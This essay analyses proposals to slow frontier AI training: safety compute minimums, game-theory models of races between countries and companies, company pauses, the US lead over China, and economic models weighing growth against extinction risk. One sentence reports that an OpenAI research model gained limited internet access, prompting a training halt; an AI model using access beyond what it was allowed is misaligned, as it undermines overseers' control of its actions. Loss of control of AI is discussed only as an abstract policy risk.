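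The AI Futures Project recommends choosing either the minimum shares or the age rule, though it would allow the age rule together with a safety minimum. That combination looks the most promising for a government worried mainly about recursive self-improvement. The minimum shares are a more direct way to shift chips from research to customers now, and they would also restrict the heavy reinforcement learning that a perplexity limit allows.

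The members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow progress sharply today, but all of them would start with a trial. They suggest a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent of a company's compute. Anthropic uses 6 per cent of its R&D compute for safety, which is about 3.6 per cent of its total compute based on its 2025 split. It would therefore have to increase its safety compute by about 40 per cent to meet a 5 per cent minimum, and to more than five times the current amount to meet a 20 per cent minimum.

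## Competition between companies and countries

A limit on training may fail if developers expect their rivals to ignore it. The argument's fifth premise is that limits can survive this pressure between companies and between countries. Opponents often compare AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The comparison holds only under certain beliefs about the risk of catastrophe and the value of being first.

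### How the risk of catastrophe changes the race

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple model. Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. If only one builds, it either controls the system and wins or loses control and causes a catastrophe for both. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Let p be the probability of losing control, W the value of winning and D the harm from a catastrophe. If neither country builds, both get zero. A country that builds while its rival pauses can expect:

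(1 − p) × W − p × D

This is negative, so that pausing is better, when:

p > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50 per cent before a country would rather pause alongside its rival. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough. The following payoffs assume that winning is worth 10, losing to the rival −10 and a catastrophe −90:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff at 2% risk | Payoff at 20% risk |
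|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Pause | 8 | −10 |
| Pause | Build | −11.6 | −26 |
| Build | Build | −1.8 | −18 |

If the risk is 2 per cent, a country does best to build whatever its rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 20 per cent, a country does best to pause if its rival pauses and to build if its rival builds. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. An agreement to pause can then last without punishments if each side trusts the other to keep it.

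How much trust a country needs depends on the payoffs. At a risk of 12 per cent, it should pause only if it is over 80 per cent sure that its rival will also pause. At 20 per cent risk, it needs to be at least 44 per cent sure, and at 50 per cent risk, 11 per cent is enough. Katzke and Futerman (2025) use similar reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* to conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty. That is true for governments that consider the danger very high, but governments that are only moderately worried would need good inspections.

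Fear of a rival's victory cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the value of losing doesn't affect the 10 per cent threshold. But that fear does increase the trust a country needs in order to hold back. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent, a country that thought losing would be as bad as a catastrophe would have to be 80 per cent sure, instead of 44 per cent, that its rival would hold back too.

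The model also assumes that p is the same whether one country builds or two. A race would probably make both less careful, and the loser might later build a dangerous system of its own. Either effect would make racing less attractive. By contrast, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of the two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence, so they cannot pause forever and can only choose how carefully to proceed. Cooperation still becomes more stable in that model when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first.

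### Leaders and followers

One country is usually ahead of the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include this gap and let a country that pauses still win later by safe methods. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable countries, with the cost of a catastrophe measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win:

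| Winner's advantage | How predictable the race is | Both race below | Both pause above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | More predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all | Less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 30% smaller | More predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the countries may end up racing or pausing, depending on what each expects the other to do. A pause is easier to reach when the prize for winning is smaller or when it is uncertain who would win.

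A joint pause is harder to reach when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice. In the more predictable winner-takes-all race, the leader would join a pause once a catastrophe was 0.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower would join only once it was 2.8 times as bad, compared with 1.6 times when the countries are equal. The follower gains more from racing while the leader pauses, because that may be its best chance of getting ahead.

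Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move the world towards a pause. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's now-revoked order on AI. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Companies that care only about profit

A company may accept more risk than a country would because it does not bear all the harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the companies always race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and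 when it is high, only keeping pace is stable.

The risk of disaster may have to be very high before two competing companies would both gain by slowing down. Suppose their profits would grow 30 per cent a year if both raced, but only 15 per cent if both kept to the pace of safety research. Keeping to that pace would be worth more to them only if the effective rate of disaster from racing exceeded about 15 per cent a year. Most people would consider a much smaller risk unacceptable. The companies would slow down at a lower risk if they also counted the harm to everyone else, or if the law made them pay for it.

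Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide a new model for months, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from breaking an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about internal models, which evaluators inside the companies could provide. In an older paper, *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found instead that teams take more risks the more they know about one another, since a team that learns it is behind has a reason to neglect safety. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to a rival who cheats. Real companies can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably applies better to an agreement with inspectors.

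### What the companies have done

In 2023, Amodei doubted that developers could make good use of the extra time from a slowdown. He now thinks they could, but his expectations about competition have changed less. In an early 2025 interview, he wanted the United States to keep a two-year lead over China and spend part of it on safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He feared that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. In his November essay, he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

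Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is admitting embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic could take by itself. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. He says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

The employees who signed the July letter on pacing, including Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, also wanted government help and an international effort. Nolan reports that, according to experts, a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want someone neutral to verify that all of them are slowing at once. Players in a stag hunt would behave this way, though companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also want an enforced agreement.

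In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to slow down. The company says no incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving models to security and safety work and is moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the lost time.

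According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace of Anthropic's unreleased models, six weeks of progress is about 5 points on its capability index, more than the 3-point gap between its best public model and OpenAI's. The actual loss should be smaller, since post-training and other research continue. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also given up part of an earlier lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

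OpenAI also announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning in August, and it stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Altman said he would delay listing the company on the stock market until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

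These pauses are evidence that a company can sometimes slow down alone. But they lasted weeks, and each company decided when to end its own, so they provide little evidence that a company would give up a year of progress while its rivals continued. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he thinks such rules would lock in the leading companies' advantage over newer rivals. Sacks also told the companies to slow down if they were worried and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspects they fear lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack.

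Companies do not need permission for a short pause, as Anthropic and OpenAI have shown. In his reply, Sacks does not address a longer pause, during which a careful company could lose its customers and the overall danger would fall very little. His point about lawsuits is useful, though, because a company that expects to pay for the damage its AI causes has a selfish reason to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants to keep that liability but thinks companies also need regulation.

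A limit that applied only to frontier models would hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up, so it would not protect Anthropic's technical lead. It could still protect profits, because if no company could build a much better model, all of them could spend less on research and sell their existing models for longer, as members of a cartel might agree to do. Costly safety requirements that also applied to small companies would be closer to the regulatory capture that Sacks describes.

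According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. This is evidence about the company's motives, but it doesn't show that the rules Amodei now proposes would be bad. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it.

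### Paying for data centres without better models

Companies have also made financial commitments that assume continued growth. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment and energy by late October 2026. Some of this is unrelated to AI, and some leases run for 30 years. If the companies spread the whole sum over ten years, they would need about $300 billion a year to cover it, before paying staff or making a profit.

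Generative AI now saves American workers about 2.2 per cent of their hours. Labour is a little over half of costs, so this is worth roughly 1.2 per cent of output, or $350 billion a year. Applying the same calculation to the earlier projections of time saved gives about $560 billion a year in 2031 if model development froze and $1 trillion if it continued. If American customers alone had to provide the $300 billion, AI companies would need to collect 86 per cent of the value of today's savings, 54 per cent of the 2031 value under a freeze, or 30 per cent if development continued.

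Customers would not pay 86 per cent of what they gain, and many would object to 54 per cent. Sales to foreign customers would reduce these shares, as would work that agents do without a person, which the projection leaves out. Revenue from existing models could therefore cover the spending if use kept growing and foreign sales were large, but the companies would have much less room for error than they would with better models.

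A slowdown would also affect prices. The AI Futures Project notes that selling more inference would keep revenue coming in while research compute fell. But if every company had more chips to rent out and no better model to offer, competition could push prices close to the cost of running the models. Customers would benefit, while companies that had borrowed heavily might be unable to repay their loans. A gradual slowdown would at least let them cancel or delay projects they had not started.

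### The American lead over China

The strongest political objection to a limit in the United States is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's estimate, based on public releases, that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. The article adds about two months to the gap because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese companies do.

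Some of China's AI progress depends on American work. Chinese developers can train on American models' answers, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and copy methods that others have already tested. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. The research group IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself would give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks China makes up about half of that lead by training on American models' answers.

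These figures suggest that a large cut in American research compute would shorten the lead by a smaller proportion. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by a little over 3 months. The minimum shares for customers and safety would reduce a company's compute for capability research about 4.7-fold. The advantage would fall from 16-fold to 3.4-fold, which corresponds to a lead of about 6 months, or 3 if Chinese companies still recovered half of it. This assumes that Chinese companies do not change how they divide their compute, and that the relationship between compute and time stays the same.

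A complete halt would use up the American lead faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up, which is longer than the current gap of four to eight months because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from. The project believes that a year would be enough to reduce the risk substantially and that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking. Waiting until then would leave little time to react if Chinese progress were hard to observe.

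If American companies kept training but released models later, Chinese companies would also get them later. ChinaTalk argues that this delay would preserve the real gap between them or even widen it. But delaying releases would not slow the growth of capability, so it would not reduce the dangers of using models inside the companies.

Training on the outputs of American models may soon become harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious requests have cut the data others can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round this. Developers who use Claude for programming can still see the actions it takes, and Chinese companies can train on those. These companies seem to be closest to the American frontier in agentic programming, the skill most useful for automating AI research. Their gap may therefore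 be smaller than the seven-month average in the area where a slowdown matters most.

Comparisons of compute also vary. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at 10-fold. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. This comparison does not measure either country's total compute, but it fits the view that China is short of advanced chips, not electricity.

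A longer lead does not necessarily make a country safer. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival about to lose the race would have a reason to attack data centres before anyone built it. If the rival could steal the model instead, the leader would have taken the risks of racing and gained little. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to stop a foreign government from stealing their models, so slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would.

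### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei regards these controls as part of pacing, because they preserve the lead that would give American companies time to be careful. Chhabra (2025), in Senate testimony for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Amodei now supports three bills that would tighten the restrictions.

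Export controls slow both the training and the use of AI in China, because the two need many of the same chips. Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind the controls, that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence wins everything.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, controls that widen the gap make it easier for the leader to pause but harder to get the follower to join. Controls therefore suit a temporary slowdown by the United States alone better than a long joint pause, unless the United States is willing to relax them in return for inspections. Amodei, however, wants to keep the controls while pursuing coordination.

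### Whether power comes from invention or use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power when they spread through an entire economy. He doubts that the country that invents a technology first gains the most power from it. Germany led the world in chemical discoveries in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the United States' success in spreading new machines and training many ordinary engineers to use them.

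If a country can remain powerful with models that are seven months old, it gains little from winning the race to build newer ones, which makes a pause easier to sustain. Ding's argument also supports policies that help businesses use existing AI. But it does not by itself support a limit on training, because a country could spread AI quickly and train larger models too.

The main objection is that AI may not follow the historical pattern. Electricity could not improve itself or carry out cyberattacks. If a model could rapidly build much stronger successors, a lead of a few months might be decisive before businesses had adopted either side's models. Katzke and Futerman accept this distinction. They think no country would pull far enough ahead to dominate the others if progress were gradual, and that rapid progress would make losing control of AI more likely. People who expect a decisive advantage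 therefore have the most reason to fear a race.

China has made AI adoption a national goal. Its "AI Plus" initiative aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. A government plan from August 2025 calls for more than 70 per cent use of smart devices and AI agents in key areas by 2027. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting models one or two years behind America's while using them in factories, robots and weapons. On this account, China already prefers using available AI to leading in training, though a chip shortage leaves it little choice.

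The American government places more weight on building the leading models and data centres. Its 2025 AI Action Plan also promotes adoption at home and exports of American AI. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that the contest will depend largely on which country innovates and spreads its systems abroad fastest. The European Union has few frontier developers, so its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 concentrates on adoption. It directs about €1 billion to fields such as health care, energy and manufacturing.

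None of the three programmes requires a limit on training. Adoption targets do not guarantee useful results, since a factory can count as a user of AI after installing one chatbot. Ding himself has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, so the size of the AI Plus programme does not prove that China will get more from existing models.

### What governments have chosen

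President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he said "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States should keep its lead. He later dismissed the companies' warnings as a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. But Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, called Amodei's proposals "pretty sensible", according to The Business Times' *Whoever wins AI wins*.

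The administration then took some of the smaller steps Amodei had asked for. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, and by December six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The White House also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement limits training, but outside auditors and a working hotline could build some of the trust needed for a later limit.

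Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the federal government had comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams. Unlike a treaty, the bill would bind only developers under American law, so its effect on the global risk would depend on America's lead over China and on whether other countries followed.

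Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that China called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. The accusation is understandable, since Amodei asks China to cooperate while arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. China might still accept an agreement that restricted both countries equally. President Xi Jinping has himself mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

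In November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Like the construction ban that Maine's governor vetoed, the resulting limits restrict the use of AI systems as well as training. If they make chips scarcer, each company will decide which activity to cut, and one that fears falling behind may protect its next training run by reducing service to customers.

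## How researchers weigh economic gains against catastrophic risk

Even a compute limit that held up under competition would be a mistake if it did society more harm than good. Economists and philosophers have built formal models to compare faster growth with the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. Nobody can measure that chance, so the models cannot determine the right policy, but they show which assumptions it depends on.

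### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines that society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a fixed percentage, g, and carries a fixed chance, δ, of human extinction. When society switches the AI off, the growth and the danger stop.

To compare consumption with lives, Jones uses the value that American policymakers place on safety. They value the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. That is about six times what an average American consumes in a year. If v is this multiple, society should keep running the AI as long as:

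δ × v < g

With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the AI is worth running until v reaches 10. The value of v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because additional goods improve their lives less while staying alive matters just as much.

How quickly v rises depends on people's utility function, which measures how much welfare they get from consumption. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on, because 2 × 6 is already more than 10.

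Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the mechanism. The model also assumes that an economy without the AI does not grow, which overstates the AI's benefit. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total risk worth accepting from about 31 to 14 per cent. In most of the other cases Houlden tried, the change was modest.

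### Comparing larger models with existing ones

The economic gains from training larger models should be compared with the gains from wide use of existing systems, because a society that stopped scaling could still expand its use of the models it has. Ordinary growth without AI is too low a baseline for judging a limit on training because it leaves out those gains.

A second model in *The A.I. Dilemma* can make this comparison. Society chooses once between two growth rates that last forever, and pays for the faster one with a single extinction risk at the start. With log utility, welfare is:

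u/r + g/r²

Here u is the value of a year of life, set at 6, r is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g is the growth rate. In Jones's figures, r is 2 per cent, half of which accounts for ordinary mortality. u/r is the value of living at today's standard, and g/r² is the value of getting richer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the economy grows 3 per cent a year with wide use of existing systems and 10 per cent with larger models.

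Existing systems: 6/0.02 + 0.03/0.02² = 300 + 75 = 375

Larger models: 6/0.02 + 0.10/0.02² = 300 + 250 = 550

If scaling carries an extinction risk p, its expected value is (1 − p) × 550. This equals the value of staying with existing systems, 375, when p is about 32 per cent, so society should scale if the risk is lower and stay with existing systems if it is higher. If larger models bring growth of only 4 per cent, the value of scaling before accounting for extinction risk is 400, and the break-even risk falls to about 6 per cent.

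Comparing scaling with a baseline of 2 per cent growth and no AI would have given a break-even risk of 36 per cent if scaling transforms the economy and 12.5 per cent if the additional gain is modest. This wrong baseline makes little difference in the first case but doubles the acceptable risk in the second.

Even permanent growth of 4 per cent is far more than the earlier estimates of AI's effect on productivity, which were one-time gains. The two highest of those estimates were 3.5 and 11 per cent. If existing systems raised consumption once by 3.5 per cent, larger models raised it once by 11 per cent, and growth was otherwise 2 per cent, the break-even risk would be about 1 per cent. To accept a one-in-three risk of extinction, someone would have to believe that larger models would bring very fast, lasting growth and that existing ones could not.

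The calculation assumes that existing systems carry no extinction risk. A small risk would change the result only slightly. If wide use of these systems carried a 2 per cent risk, the break-even risk for scaling to reach 10 per cent growth would rise from 32 to 33 per cent.

### When extra wealth matters less

Log utility favours taking the gamble more than the other usual assumptions do. Many economists think that as people get richer, marginal utility, the welfare from a little more consumption, falls faster than log utility implies. Jones uses a parameter, γ, for how fast it falls. When consumption doubles, marginal utility falls to a half if γ is 1 (log utility), to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3.

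If γ is greater than 1, welfare has an upper limit. With γ at 2, a year of life today is worth 6 and a year of life with infinite wealth is worth 7. Risking a life worth 6 to gain at most 1 more is attractive only if the risk is small. Jones's formula gives these break-even risks:

| Growth with larger models | Growth without them | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3%, existing systems | 32% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
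| 10% | 2%, no AI | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 4% | 3%, existing systems | 6% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 2%, no AI | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 3%, existing systems | Anything below 100% | 5.7% | 1.9% |

With log utility, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) above 1, the value for log utility. With γ at 2 or 3, the acceptable risk is a few per cent at most, however much growth AI brings.

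Opinions should also differ between rich and poor people, because the same percentage growth gives someone with a low income a larger welfare gain relative to the value of staying alive. That person could reasonably accept a risk that a wealthy person would refuse.

### Lives saved by medicine

Better medicine can justify much larger risks, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do. Suppose γ is 2 and larger models halve the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If existing systems save no lives, the acceptable risk of scaling to 10 per cent growth rises from 3.4 to 28 per cent.

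The acceptable risk also depends on what existing systems could achieve. If their wide use in medicine lowered the death rate to 0.8 per cent, the acceptable risk would be 20 per cent. If existing systems could also halve the death rate, it would be 3 per cent. The medical argument for scaling therefore depends on how many deaths only larger models could prevent. If most of the delay in medicine comes from clinical trials and getting treatments to patients, a better model would help less than the calculation assumes.

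### Future generations

Giving future generations more weight, by lowering r, can either reduce or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and no medical gains, reducing r from 2 to 0.1 per cent cuts the acceptable risk from 3.4 to 0.3 per cent, because extinction would destroy a long future that was already going to be good. With log utility, the acceptable risk rises from 32 to 44 per cent when r falls to 1 per cent, because faster growth makes people in the distant future enormously better off.

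Medical gains can reverse the cautious result. Jones finds that with almost no discounting, society should accept a risk of about 90 per cent to halve the death rate, even with γ at 3. The acceptable risk is this high partly because the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. If the number of births per year is fixed, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. Someone who doesn't think a larger population makes the world better would accept less risk.

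Jones points out a more basic weakness in the model, which treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, since each person faces the same danger. Many people think extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. The model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

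In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. The baseline assumption is a 1 per cent chance of extinction ten years from now. Jones also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

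With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations. The share is this large because policymakers place a high value on lives. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

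Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. Average optimal spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending against catastrophes. The weak point in Jones's estimate is how effective the spending would be. There is no evidence on how much of the risk an additional trillion dollars would remove, and safety research may not have enough skilled people to use the money.

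The same value of life, $10 million, gives a rough estimate of how much a training freeze would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. Under the earlier projection of working hours saved, a five-year freeze would leave American output about 1.5 per cent lower in the final year. If the loss grew steadily from zero and disappeared after the freeze, it would total about $3,200 per person. The freeze would be worth that cost if it lowered each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points, or 1 in 3,000.

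This estimate of the freeze's cost is too low, because the projection leaves out new products and discoveries, including medicines. Suppose that over those five years better models would have prevented a number of deaths equal to just 3 per cent of one year's total. The loss of life would then be about as large a harm as the lost output, and the freeze would have to reduce risk by twice as much to be justified.

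### Gradual adoption when harms are uncertain

Jones's choice is all or nothing, but a country can let some industries use a technology before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to have a serious harmful use, which they call a disaster, some sectors that have already switched cannot go back.

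They start with a 20 per cent probability that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, so every year without one is evidence that the technology is safe. The probability falls to 13 per cent after ten years and 8 per cent after twenty. A sector should switch when:

gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if that happens

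In one example, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot go back to the old one, and a disaster does harm worth one to five times what the new technology produces in a sector. The new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years, starting slowly and speeding up as the risk of a disaster fades.

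If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies a longer delay because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. This holds only when the harm would exceed the technology's output. In sectors with smaller potential harms, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Much of the delay comes from the model's assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting at first. Under the model's rule, the safest sectors would switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43. If the new technology were 20 per cent better from the start, the safest sectors would switch after about 3 years, but the most dangerous would still wait about 36. Since AI already saves many workers time, the model supports delay in dangerous uses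 much more strongly than delay everywhere.

The model also gives a reason not to encourage every use of existing systems, because the lasting harm in it comes from adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots that turn out to harm learning. Companies will tend to adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. As remedies, Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes on use and a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes high-risk ones wait until a set date.

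Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about harms equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology is the one most open to challenge. People discover many of AI's faults by using it, so a delay would mean finding them later. They accept that this could justify early experiments in a few sectors. Uncertainty about rules can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024), who also studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are unknown, cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell 35 per cent after courts or legislators seemed likely to extend product liability.

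### Bostrom's case against long delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that waiting to build superintelligence is itself dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might find cures for ageing and most diseases. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

Bostrom's argument considers only people alive now, a view philosophers call person-affecting. These people have about 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase expected lifespan as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If successful superintelligence added only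 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

Society does not have to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Another year of waiting lowers the risk at launch, but about 2.5 per cent of people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

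Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5 per cent), m₁ is the rate after it (0.07 per cent), and s is the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, s is about 10.5 per cent, and society should launch once the risk falls to about 19 per cent. This risk is acceptable because another year of research would reduce it by only about two percentage points, and nearly as many people would die during that year.

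The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for many combinations of assumptions, including these:

| Starting risk | Yearly reduction in risk | No discounting | Discounting at 3% | Discounting at 3%, life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |
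| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | None |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |

A short delay is enough when safety research progresses quickly, but if it barely progresses, waiting achieves little unless the starting risk is very high or people care less about the distant future. Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers can study a system capable of superintelligence, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

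In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent". But Bostrom's own figures support a delay of years in many cases, and anyone who thinks the risk is 50 per cent could cite them to argue for a pause.

More seriously, the calculation leaves out everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom acknowledges this and says the best timing overall would depend on factors the paper does not cover. In 2003, he argued that very long delays could be best if they made humanity's survival more likely.

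The omission greatly shortens the recommended wait. Suppose that only humanity's survival counted, and that other dangers, such as nuclear war, carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the same method would recommend waiting about 29 years instead of 8 months, until the risk was below 1 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a similar trade-off and found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who cared about their own survival would accept a higher one.

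Bostrom's conclusion also depends on medicine improving little without superintelligence. He writes that waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense if people expected other treatments to cut the rate of ageing by 90 per cent within five years. Existing AI might help find such treatments. If it did, its wide use would greatly reduce the harm from a long limit on training.

### What waiting is worth

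Waiting to train larger models can also be valuable because society may learn how dangerous they are before deciding whether to build them. Economists call this option value. It is greatest when one choice is much harder to reverse than the other, as training a larger model would be if it caused human extinction.

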